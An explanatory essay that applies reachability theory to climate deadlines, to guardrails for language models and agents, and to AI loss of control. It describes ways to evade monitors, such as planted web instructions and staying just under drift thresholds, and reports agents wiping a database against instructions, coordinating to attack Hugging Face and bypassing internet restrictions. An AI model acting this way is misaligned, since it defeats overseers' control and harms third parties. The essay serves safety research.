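Governments defined failure when they agreed on temperature targets in Paris in 2015. Nothing abrupt has to happen when warming passes a target, and one scientist in PBS's *Global warming will exceed 1.5 degree limit, UN says* denies that the limit is "some magical climate cliff". How close warming is to a target also depends on the baseline. Aengenheyster and colleagues used the average for 1861–1880. An 18th-century baseline adds 0.13°C to the warming so far, which moves the deadline for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C under moderate action from 2022 to 2016.

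The dynamics were known well enough to give useful dates, but not precise ones. A 10% change in the factor that scales the heating from CO₂ moves the 2051 limit eight years later or six years earlier. The other parameters that Aengenheyster and colleagues tested move it by four years at most. Later estimates of the 1.5°C budget are also smaller. For a 50% chance of meeting that target, the 2018 model's figures imply that about 12 years of emissions remained at the start of 2025, whereas Reisinger puts the remainder at less than four. The two estimates are not fully comparable, since the 2018 budget permits temporary overshoot before 2100.

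Temperatures in single years vary too much to show whether the long-term average has crossed a limit. The Climate Centre reports that in May 2026 the World Meteorological Organization estimated a 75% chance that the 2026–2030 average would exceed 1.5°C. According to Eos, two studies in 2025 concluded that the Earth had probably already entered the 20-year period whose average will exceed 1.5°C. Only later measurements can confirm this, and Aengenheyster and colleagues expected that people would identify such crossings in hindsight.

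The controls were the weakest part of the calculation because researchers had to assume how fast people could replace fossil fuels and how much CO₂ they could later remove. Changing those assumptions moved the 2°C deadline by up to 23 years.

The two deadline studies also assumed a single decision-maker, whereas governments decide separately. Hindustan Times' *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century* reports that UNEP's 2026 projections were worse than the previous year's partly because the United States had withdrawn from the Paris Agreement. Even though the climate itself is not an opponent, a guaranteed kernel would have to allow for whatever any large emitter might do, and neither study attempts to calculate one.

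The researchers had to simplify the problem to make it small enough to solve. Their seven-variable model can reproduce the average warming in much larger models because average warming closely follows total emissions. But the seven-variable model has no tipping points, so it cannot show how much earlier they would make the deadline.

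## Reachability methods applied to language models and agents

Language models have no simple description comparable to the seven-variable climate model, so most researchers who apply reachability to them use a neural network to summarise the state, as the robotics researchers did with camera images.

A large language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on the text so far and then adding it to that text. The text so far therefore serves as the state, and the model supplies the dynamics. The control is any intervention that can change what comes next, and the failure set is the text that somebody has ruled out.

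An *agent* is a language model that can also take actions, such as clicking a button on a web page, and that receives the result of each action before choosing the next. Its state has to include things outside the text, such as a bank balance, and its dynamics have to describe how the agent's actions change them.

### Why checking each reply is not enough

Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fisac argued for combining control theory with generative AI in *Human-AI Safety*. In one example, a child home alone asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. The chatbot says to put the kernels in a bowl, which is harmless advice by itself, and then to put the bowl in the microwave. A metal bowl can start a fire there, so the chatbot should have specified a microwave-safe bowl in the first step.

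*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) similarly criticizes many existing *guardrails*, the programs that check a model's inputs or outputs, for assessing each step of generation separately. Such guardrails may detect a harmful outcome only once the model is committed to it.

Bajcsy and Fisac think that control theory and generative AI have complementary strengths. Control theorists can analyse how present actions limit future ones, but they usually rely on crude, hand-written models of people. Generative AI can represent almost any situation and simulate how people might respond, but its developers have no mature method for working out where a long interaction may lead.

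They distinguish people's values, which an AI should satisfy as well as it can, from their needs, which it must never violate. The needs define the failure set F, and the safe states are

Ω = { z₀ : ∃ AI policy, ∀ permitted human behaviour, ∀ t ≥ 0, z(t) ∉ F }

This is the guaranteed kernel with a person in the opponent's role. The person need not be hostile, but the AI cannot predict their actions with certainty. The designers choose which human behaviour to account for. They might include anything a person could conceivably do, or exclude cases where people knowingly hurt themselves.

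The state z is the AI's internal representation of the interaction, and F contains the states in which the AI judges that a failure may have occurred. The definition therefore covers only harms the AI can recognise. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that a chatbot may not detect the psychological effect of a racist remark.

Bajcsy and Fisac prove that a safety filter can keep any AI model out of the failure set F forever if the starting state is safe, the person stays within the permitted behaviour, and the filter correctly predicts whether its fallback actions would work. The theorem doesn't include a method for building a filter that predicts this correctly. They expect learned filters to offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future.

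Several researchers have since tried to build or specify such systems. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) presents BRT-Align, which monitors and steers a model's text. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) presents ReGuard, a guardrail for agents. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) proposes the Agent Viability Framework for agents that companies use in their operations. The table shows how each defines the parts of a control problem.

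| | BRT-Align | ReGuard, driving test | Agent Viability Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The model's internal numbers for the latest token | The car's position and heading, described in text | Seven quantities, mostly statistics of the agent's recent behaviour |
| Control | A small change to those numbers | A steering instruction | Tightening the limits on the agent, or stopping it |
| Dynamics | The language model itself | A driving simulator | Not specified |
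| Failure set | Text that a classifier rates as offensive | Hitting an obstacle or leaving the road | Too much drift, unfairness or instability |

### A monitor for offensive text

The exact state of a running language model includes stored numbers for every earlier token, so the state grows with each new token. Karnik and Bansal replace it with an *embedding*, a fixed-length list of numbers from the model's twentieth layer as it processes the latest token. They also assume that the model always picks the most likely next token, so each state has only one future. In ordinary use, models often pick at random among likely tokens, so the same text can continue in many ways.

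For the failure set they use an existing classifier, trained on about 58 million tweets, that estimates the probability that a text is offensive. The safety margin is

l = 0.5 − probability of being offensive

so a text fails once the classifier rates it at 50% or more. A second neural network then learns to predict, from the embedding, the lowest margin that the rest of the response will reach.

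Karnik and Bansal trained this network in two ways. The first version uses reinforcement learning to pass low margins backwards from later tokens to earlier ones, much as the value function passes them backwards in time. The second learns only whether the finished response is offensive. They tested both on five open models with 1.5 billion to 20 billion parameters. The table shows the results for one of them, Llama2-7b, alongside two earlier methods that also treat text generation as a control problem.

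| Monitor | Unsafe completions correctly classified | Safe completions correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| BRT-Align, reinforcement learning | 98.5% | 75.0% |
| BRT-Align, final outcome only | 96.0% | 84.0% |
| SAP | 100% | 0.5% |
| RE-Control | 0% | 100% |

BRT-Align clearly does better than the earlier methods, but they were easy to beat here, since one flagged almost everything and the other almost nothing. It also misclassifies a quarter of safe completions, which produces many false alarms because most completions are safe. On one set of test prompts, about 14% of Llama2-7b's responses were offensive. If the monitor's accuracy is the same there, it will flag 139 of the 141 offensive responses in every thousand, along with 215 inoffensive ones. On another set, where 4% were offensive, about six out of seven alarms would be false.

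Karnik and Bansal report that the reinforcement-learning version gives 7 to 10 tokens' warning on average. In one example, a model continues a story about a footballer in a restaurant, and the monitor raises an alarm several words before another character insults him. For each model, they report the position of the first flagged token, which ranges from about the seventh to the twelfth. The alarm therefore comes early in the response, but these positions don't show how long before the offensive words it comes.

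The classifier detects offensive language, so politely worded instructions for a crime may pass as safe. One of the test sets consists of 3,000 prompts that ask for harmful instructions, yet the classifier rated at least 96% of every model's responses as safe. The safety rates alone don't show whether the models refused most of the requests or answered them without offensive language.

### Failing if left alone

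The value function described earlier assumes the best available control. Karnik and Bansal begin with a definition of this kind, but what they compute has no controls in it:

V(z) = min over times of l

This is the smallest margin on the path the model will follow if nobody intervenes. They describe a harmful completion as "inevitable" when this value is zero or less, but it is inevitable only without intervention, like a crash when nobody is at the wheel. If a car is coasting toward a wall at 20 m/s, a monitor that looks five seconds ahead will raise an alarm 100 m from the wall, although a driver could still stop from 25 m. The robotic filters described earlier account for the available controls, so a negative value means that the system will fail "despite the best efforts", as Cao and Bansal put it.

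BRT-Align's steering shows that many of the states it flags are recoverable. When the value falls to a chosen threshold, the program tries small random changes to the embedding and keeps the one with the highest predicted value. Karnik and Bansal tested this on prompts that produced an offensive response without steering. The table shows how often the final response was acceptable.

| Model | BRT-Align, reinforcement learning | Better of the two earlier methods |
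|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 85% | 33% |
| Llama2-7b | 73% | 48% |
| Ministral-8B | 69% | 38% |
| Falcon-7B | 54% | 30% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67% | 40% |

If the boundary had marked the point of no return, all these figures would have been zero. In the terms of Heitzig and colleagues, BRT-Align estimates the boundary of the shelters, which are the states from which the system stays safe without management. The point of no return lies further out, at the boundary of the states from which management can still save the system.

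The failed attempts don't locate that edge either, because the steering tries only small random changes and scores each one by what would happen with no further steering. Ending the response is a simpler control. If stopping is allowed, the viability kernel contains every text that is not already offensive, and the last chance to act comes just before the token that would make the text offensive.

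The uncontrolled boundary is still useful for deciding when to pay attention to a response, but a filter that intervenes at that boundary will interfere more than necessary. Karnik and Bansal call their filter "least restrictive" because it doesn't change a response until the alarm goes off, but a filter based on the viability kernel could intervene later.

Some of the steered text is also strange. Steering diverted one model from a passage about sexual violence to a question about how the reader would feel in the shoes of a "5000mm snowstorm". It also made responses less closely related to their prompts on average. The success rates may be somewhat inflated because the same classifier supplied the training signal and judged the results, so the steering could have learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

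### Recovering instead of refusing

Bajcsy and Fisac also supervised the work on ReGuard, which does include the controls. Pandya and colleagues define failure by what happens in the world, such as a collision or an overspent budget, not by the wording of the agent's output. They trained a small language model with 1 billion parameters to estimate whether the agent can still avoid failure after a proposed action and, if it can't, to supply a safer one.

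In the main test, an agent drives a simulated car past obstacles by choosing to turn left, turn right or go straight. It receives only a written description of its surroundings. The car's true state is just two coordinates and a heading, so Pandya and colleagues could also train a guardrail with direct access to it for comparison. The table shows the results when each guardrail controlled the car throughout.

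| Guardrail | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Trained to copy that guardrail's actions | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on another language model's safety ratings | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no special training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

A language model can evidently learn from text descriptions how to recover if its training signal is accurate. The version that copied correct actions came close to the best result, but those actions would not be available in a messier environment. When another language model rated the actions instead, the success rate fell by almost half. GPT-5 was tested at its minimal reasoning setting, so its result is weak evidence about what larger models can do.

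ReGuard tends to be overconfident about recovery. When its own fallback actions could keep the car safe, it correctly predicted this 99% of the time. When they could not, it predicted the failure only 56% of the time and treated the rest of these cases as recoverable. BRT-Align's errors on Llama2-7b, by contrast, are mostly false alarms.

A better driver might still have avoided some of these failures after ReGuard's fallback could not. A guardrail with weak fallback actions has to intervene earlier, so its boundary depends on how effective those actions are as well as on the road.

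Pandya and colleagues also tested a guardrail that refuses to continue. They trained a version of LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, to predict whether the next action would cause a crash, and halted the simulation whenever it predicted one. This produced the lowest failure rate of any guardrail, but only because a halted simulation cannot record a crash, whereas a real car would keep moving. The success rate was no better than without the guardrail.

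Adding recovery actions to LlamaGuard made little difference, even when those actions were nearly as good as the best guardrail's. LlamaGuard checked only one step ahead, so it often triggered its alarm too late for recovery. ReGuard learned its alarm and recovery actions together, so it usually intervened early enough for the actions to work.

### Five items to remove

An agent can also pass a point of no return in the shopping test. It must bring a shopping cart within a $50 budget before checkout, and it can remove at most five items. It can succeed exactly when the total, minus the prices of the most expensive items it can still remove, is no more than $50.

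Suppose a cart contains five items at $20 and five at $9, for a total of $145. Removing all the $20 items leaves $45, so the starting state is viable. If the agent first removes a $9 item, it has four removals left and can get the total no lower than $56, so failure is certain even though the first removal lowered the total.

One of the untrained models failed in a similar way, by removing items without accounting for the larger ones that would remain. Pandya and colleagues tested only eight starting carts. ReGuard succeeded with seven and its base model with five, a difference that could easily be luck. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without special training.

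### Advice that a driver can ignore

In a third test, the guardrail advises a driver, played by another language model, instead of steering the car. The table shows the results when the guardrail gives advice only if it predicts danger.

| Simulated driver | Success without guardrail | Success with guardrail | Share of steps with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.9% | 64.2% | 62.1% |
| Listens only to urgent advice | 26.4% | 41.6% | 72.4% |

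The control input in this test is a sentence, and its effect depends on whether the driver follows it. ReGuard learned to stress the danger and put its instruction in capital letters for the reluctant driver. Pandya and colleagues had given it the correct steering action, so the test measures its ability to persuade the driver rather than to find a safe path. Bajcsy and Fisac warn that someone could use the same kind of long-range planning to manipulate people.

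All these experiments needed a simulator that reliably detects whether an action led to failure. Pandya and colleagues say that obtaining one remains an open problem for many kinds of agent. A program can count crashes or dollars, but simulating whether an email will damage someone's career is much harder. ReGuard also learns one fixed definition of failure, so changing the budget or the rules may require retraining.

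### A kernel that cannot be empty

Marín and Chaudhary observe that an agent can stay within its permissions and still become unsafe as its behaviour changes. Their framework monitors how far the agent's transactions and use of software tools have drifted from normal, whether the agent treats some groups of customers worse than others, and whether the monitoring itself is stable. An automatic controller may stop the agent or tighten its limits, but only a person may loosen them.

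They prove that the resulting viability kernel is not empty. The proof relies on the definition, which lets the controller stop the agent in any state and counts a stopped agent as acceptable. The controller can therefore stop the agent whenever it is about to break a limit, so every acceptable state is viable. LaValle forbade this kind of escape in robot planning.

Marín and Chaudhary call the theorem "deliberately weak". It doesn't show that the agent can keep working within its limits. For that, tightening would have to correct the agent's behaviour faster than drift changes it, which they assume as a working hypothesis and leave for others to test. They also leave it to future work to choose equations for the drift. Without such equations, nobody can calculate where the kernel's boundary would lie if stopping were not an option.

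They defend the one-way controller by arguing that too much restriction causes problems that can be reversed, while too little can cause permanent harm. This is often true of payments, since someone can approve a blocked transfer later, but not of the agent steering a car, where refusing to act can cause a crash.

Stopping an agent also does not undo what it has already done. In one of the framework's worked examples, an attacker makes a series of $4,800 transfers to the same destination, each just under the $5,000 limit that would require a second approval. The overall safety score barely changes, because the statistics behind it do not capture the pattern. A separate rule blocks the fifth transfer, but the first four, totaling $19,200, have already gone through.

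That score is a weighted average of the agent's distances from its three limits, and the framework extends the score's recent trend in a straight line to forecast when it will reach zero. In another example, an agent that screens loan applications gradually becomes unfair to a minority group. After 300 applications, the score is 0.76 and falling slowly, so the framework forecasts failure near application 1,519. But on the same trend, the agent breaks the fairness limit near application 481. The average stays high because the agent is still far from its other two limits.

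Marín and Chaudhary describe the forecast as conservative because it never comes earlier than the first broken limit. But this means it can come too late, which is the more dangerous error for a warning. Their framework also tracks each limit separately, and in the example it responds to the growing unfairness at application 300. Like BRT-Align's value function, the forecast describes what will happen if nothing changes, so even an accurate one would not give the last moment for intervention.

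Both examples use assumed numbers, and Marín and Chaudhary report no measured detection rates or false alarms. They compare the design with eleven failures from a two-week exercise in which researchers attacked working agents. They rate its coverage as high for two failures, partial for eight and low for one.

### Guarantees from an agent's records

BRT-Align and ReGuard rely on learned value functions, and their test results do not prove that either boundary is correct. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) aims for a statistical guarantee instead. It treats the language model as the controller and the software around it as the system under control. It uses records of past tasks to calculate an upper limit on the probability of irreversible harm during a task of limited length. The limit holds at a chosen level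 of confidence for every model that operates through the paper's filter.

One limit can cover many models, as a simplified example shows. Suppose an agent's records contain 3,000 independent uses of a tool, and none caused irreversible harm. This gives 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.1% per use. If the filter allows at most 20 uses in a task, the total risk is below 2%, no matter which model chooses when to use the tool. Limiting the agent to 10 uses halves that bound.

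The records must distinguish the situations that matter. If all 3,000 uses deleted temporary files, they provide little evidence about the risk of deleting customer records. The paper tests one filter, built from a scripted agent's records, with that agent and three open language models.

An attacker can invalidate such a limit by changing how the software responds, for example by planting instructions on a web page the agent will read, because the records only measure how often harm occurred before the attack.

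Attackers can also adapt to a monitor. Karnik and Bansal included prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, but other researchers had written those prompts without BRT-Align in mind. Someone who could observe its alarms might keep rewording a prompt until none appeared. Karnik and Bansal leave tests against such attackers to future work. Marín and Chaudhary also acknowledge that an attacker who understands their drift thresholds could keep an agent's behaviour just below them.

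## Which conditions hold for advanced AI

Each guardrail experiment covered one model and one specified kind of failure, such as a crash or an offensive sentence. A larger worry is that people could lose control over advanced AI as a whole, and that the last chance to prevent this could pass unnoticed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi thinks it realistic, though unlikely, that humanity will pass the point of no return during 2027.

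That is a judgement, not a calculation. The patrol crew could calculate their turning point because they had defined failure, knew the dynamics, could observe their state, knew which controls they had, faced no opponent and had a problem small enough to solve. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on whether each of these conditions holds for AI.

### What counts as losing control

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report reserves the term for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control".

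In Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compare the EU code's definition of loss of control with the Safety Report's. One test case is a coding agent that wiped a production database despite explicit instructions not to make any changes. This is a loss of control under a literal reading of the EU code's definition, because the user could not reliably direct the agent. It is not one under the Safety Report's definition, because people easily regained control. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters of the EU code meant to include such small events.

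The EU definition corresponds to leaving the constraint set, and the Safety Report's to leaving the capture basin, the larger set from which the system can still come back. The match is loose because "no clear path" describes what people can see, whereas a capture basin depends on whether a path exists. If a workable plan exists but nobody has thought of it, the Safety Report's definition may apply before the system reaches the point of no return.

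Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of them concrete enough for a cost estimate. They sort loss-of-control events into three degrees.

| Degree | What it covers | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that is easy to stop | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction | 4 |

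The line between the first two is about $1.4 billion of economic loss, adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. A bounded loss resembles warming that passes 1.5°C and later falls back below it. A strict loss is what Heitzig and colleagues call a trench. Most of the concrete scenarios are therefore recoverable failures, and each of those has a second boundary for recovery.

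A dollar threshold is a poor guide to the second boundary. Stix and colleagues wanted to rate severity and persistence separately, but they had to use the same cost estimate for both. A loss that costs little at first but can't be reversed would therefore score low on persistence. For example, if thieves copied a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, the immediate damage might be small, but nobody could be sure of deleting every copy.

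*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from what people want to keep doing and defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose control in this sense without any AI gaining it, for instance if AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts.

On this view, people can lose control at one level and keep it at another. If only four of the *Titanic*'s compartments had flooded, the crew would have lost those compartments but kept the ship. It sank because a fifth flooded too. Losses of control are also often temporary. A truck driver who skids on a wet road, for example, may recover and still arrive safely.

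Chin and colleagues say that control is lost when someone's systems are "no longer on track" to achieve their goals reliably. This criterion describes where the systems are heading, so it is closer to BRT-Align's alarms than to the boundary of a viability kernel. They also let whoever sets the goal decide what "reliably" means, which makes sense for a concept that has to cover both thermostats and governments, but a calculation would need a numerical value for it.

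In *The date of AI Takeover*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defines the point of no return as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. This definition doesn't refer to anything an AI does, and the day could come years before anyone deploys a superhuman AI.

His definition sets a boundary that depends only on the controls available to one group. The group could pass it without any change in the AI systems, for example if a government stopped taking the group's advice, and that government might still be able to act on its own. The date when the group passes the boundary is useful for someone deciding whether a ten-year career plan can produce results in time, but it does not show that nobody can prevent the failure.

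### Which quantities would describe the state

A list of state variables is incomplete if two situations can have the same values for every quantity on it but different possible futures.

Any list for AI would include what the systems can do, but researchers disagree about which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, how they combine and at what level they become dangerous. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend acting on three things outside the model:

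- its *deployment context*, meaning what people use it for and where;
- its *affordances*, meaning the ways it could affect the world;
- its *permissions*, meaning which of those ways it has authority to use.

The state should also include all three. A mediocre agent that controls part of a power grid can do more damage than a highly capable one with no access to anything.

The model's state also needs to include how well people can work without AI. Chin and colleagues describe how people lose skills after long reliance on AI, and how organisations cut staff in the mistaken belief that AI can replace them. If two companies have equally capable agents but only one has engineers who could still do the work unaided, a month without AI would inconvenience that company and cause a crisis at the other. A model that tracked only AI capability would put both companies in the same state.

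OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, offers some candidate quantities. The company argues that AI developers should have to report indicators of *recursive self-improvement*, the process in which AI speeds up the development of later AI. Its own indicators include agents' success rates, researchers' spending on agents and working time devoted to safety. "Research ability" is itself several quantities, since agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

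A model of advanced AI with twenty quantities would be far too large to compute on a grid, but a model with fewer might suffice. Seven variables were enough to calculate the 2035 climate deadline because average warming closely follows total emissions. A similar relationship might make a small model of human control over AI possible, but nobody has established one.

Safety engineers have a method that can work without a full description of the system's state. They diagram who controls what, and through which instruments, then look for ways each link could fail. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) adapt this method to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They point out that older hazard analysis suits systems that do not learn and whose objectives stay fixed, conditions that AI systems often do not meet.

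Their analysis covers a simple setup with one controller. It does not yet fully cover the cases that matter most here: groups of agents, systems that improve themselves, controllers that are part human and part AI, and situations with no single controller. Barrett and colleagues call it an open question whether the method would work for AI with general human-level ability.

### How fast things are moving

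The best-known measure of the speed of AI progress is the *time horizon*. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines the 50% horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that an AI agent completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clearer criteria for success than most real work.

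The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, and one could extrapolate that growth to calculate a deadline. As an invented example, suppose the horizon is 16 hours today, people can no longer restore control once it reaches 160 hours, and an effective response takes 365 days. Nobody has shown that such a threshold exists.

Going from 16 to 160 hours takes log₂(10), or 3.32, doublings. If D is the doubling time in days, the last day to start the response is

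3.32 × D − 365

days from now. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times of 89 days since 2024, 131 days since 2023 and 196 days since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports one of four months, or about 122 days.

| Doubling time | Days until 160 hours | Last day to start |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 296 | 69 days ago |
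| 122 days | 405 | 40 days from now |
| 131 days | 435 | 70 days from now |
| 196 days | 651 | 286 days from now |

The deadline passed more than two months ago under the first doubling time and is over nine months away under the last. The two dates are almost a year apart, although both doubling times come from the same organisation's measurements. The deadline is in the future only if the doubling time is longer than 110 days, and the published estimates fall on both sides of that.

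The other inputs affect the dates as much. Doubling the threshold to 320 hours moves every date one doubling time later, and cutting the response time to 180 days moves them all 185 days later.

The deadline also depends on the choice of test tasks, so it can change even when the models don't. When METR switched to a larger set of tasks and new software for running them, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In the example, that makes the last day to start 113 days earlier.

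Exponential growth is an assumption. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on one index of well-defined tasks had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty.

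If AI speeds up its own development, the doubling time may keep shrinking. Suppose the first doubling takes 122 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon would then reach 160 hours after 359 days instead of 405, and the last day to start would have been six days ago.

There are also reasons to expect slower growth. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and has no confidence in that conclusion.

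Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, largely from internal OpenAI data, that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, so the 50% horizon on those tasks was still only a few hours. If the horizon starts at three hours and the threshold stays at 160 hours, the four-month doubling time leaves about 335 days to start the response instead of 40.

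The same data are less reassuring about how fast the horizon is growing. In October, agents succeeded 35% of the time on tasks of four to eight hours, a higher rate than they managed in March on tasks half as long. So at that level of reliability, the horizon more than doubled in about seven months. Naam uses an 80% success rate instead, and finds that the horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts he criticises predicted. The relevant doubling time may therefore depend on how reliable an AI must be to become dangerous, which nobody knows.

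A tenfold increase in task length may not add the same amount of difficulty at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A trend that includes progress through the 2-to-30-minute range may overestimate how quickly time horizons will grow from here.

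### How well anyone can read the state

The starting value in the example is also uncertain. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks. If the true horizon is 32 hours when the measured one is 16, every deadline comes one doubling time earlier. Under the doubling-time estimates of 89, 122 and 196 days, the last day to start would then be 158 days ago, 82 days ago and 90 days from now, respectively.

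Better measures can fix some of this. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Such tasks reveal more about judgement, but people have to score them, which takes time.

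Other researchers have also run out of difficult tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no CoT time horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 benchmarks from *Think Fast*, which measures what models can do without first writing out their reasoning. The model scored at least 98% on ten of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5. Even a rough estimate of the model's time horizon required adding ten imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks.

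Harder tasks do not help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models records of AI conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. The experiment did not measure how often models behave differently when they recognise a test. Chin and colleagues note that Meta's 2026 safety policy lists awareness of tests and of monitors among the capabilities that could contribute to a loss of control.

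How much someone can see also depends on who they are. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Outsiders also see the state after a delay. Anthropic had earlier published an estimated speed-up of 1.7 times, as Infobae reports, and the figure rose to 1.9 once the evaluators included models the company had not yet released.

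Insiders may not have a clear view either. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. Even with the full data, researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of it.

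A threshold can therefore be crossed before anyone announces it. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. This is her reading, not a finding by the company. If she is right, people recognised the crossing only afterwards, despite having defined the threshold in advance and employed specialists to look for it. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem" because the moment it happens may be hard to identify, especially beforehand.

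### Whether anyone is working against the controller

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

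The agents acted together against the wishes of the people in charge, but they did not necessarily want the system to fail. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked. An attack for that purpose can do real damage without being part of a lasting effort to stop people from regaining control. Better evidence of strategic opposition would be agents that hid their access for weeks, kept some of it in reserve and changed their methods as the defenders responded.

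The incident still changes the calculation, because a guaranteed kernel depends on what an opponent can do, whatever its reasons. An analyst who believed the agents were isolated might have treated their errors as independent. Independent errors largely cancel out, so those of 1,200 agents typically add up to about 35 times the error of one agent. If all the agents push in the same direction, the total is 1,200 times the error of one. After July, it would be hard to justify leaving coordination out of the set of permitted actions.

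The agents also benefited from OpenAI's delay in identifying them. The attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI determined on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Like the driver with the delayed display, a controller that learns of a move a week later needs a larger margin.

People can be opponents too, not only AI systems. Someone who steals a model's weights may want to remove its safeguards. Competing developers usually do not want a disaster, but each has a reason to keep going when another stops. Stix and colleagues also allow for "pure malfunctions", which involve no opponent. One could model malfunctions as random and thieves as adversaries, but it is unclear which treatment suits the AI systems themselves.

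A cautious analysis would treat future AI systems as opponents, but nobody has an upper limit on their strength like the one on the truck's engine. Without such a limit, the guaranteed kernel may be empty, in which case assuming the worst would give no useful boundary.

### Which controls people would use

AI developers paused or delayed some training in 2026. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted some of its higher-risk training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

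In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The company then said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

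Pausing is therefore a real control, and companies have used it even though it set them back somewhat. But each company chose when to pause, how much of its work to include and when to resume. Companies have also weakened earlier promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The White House accord that Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed in September is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (September 2026).

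Anyone calculating a boundary has to decide whether to count controls that people might not use. The boundary may be far away if the controls include a pause by every developer, but much closer if they include only what somebody can compel. The climate deadlines had the same weakness, since governments could cut emissions faster than they were willing to.

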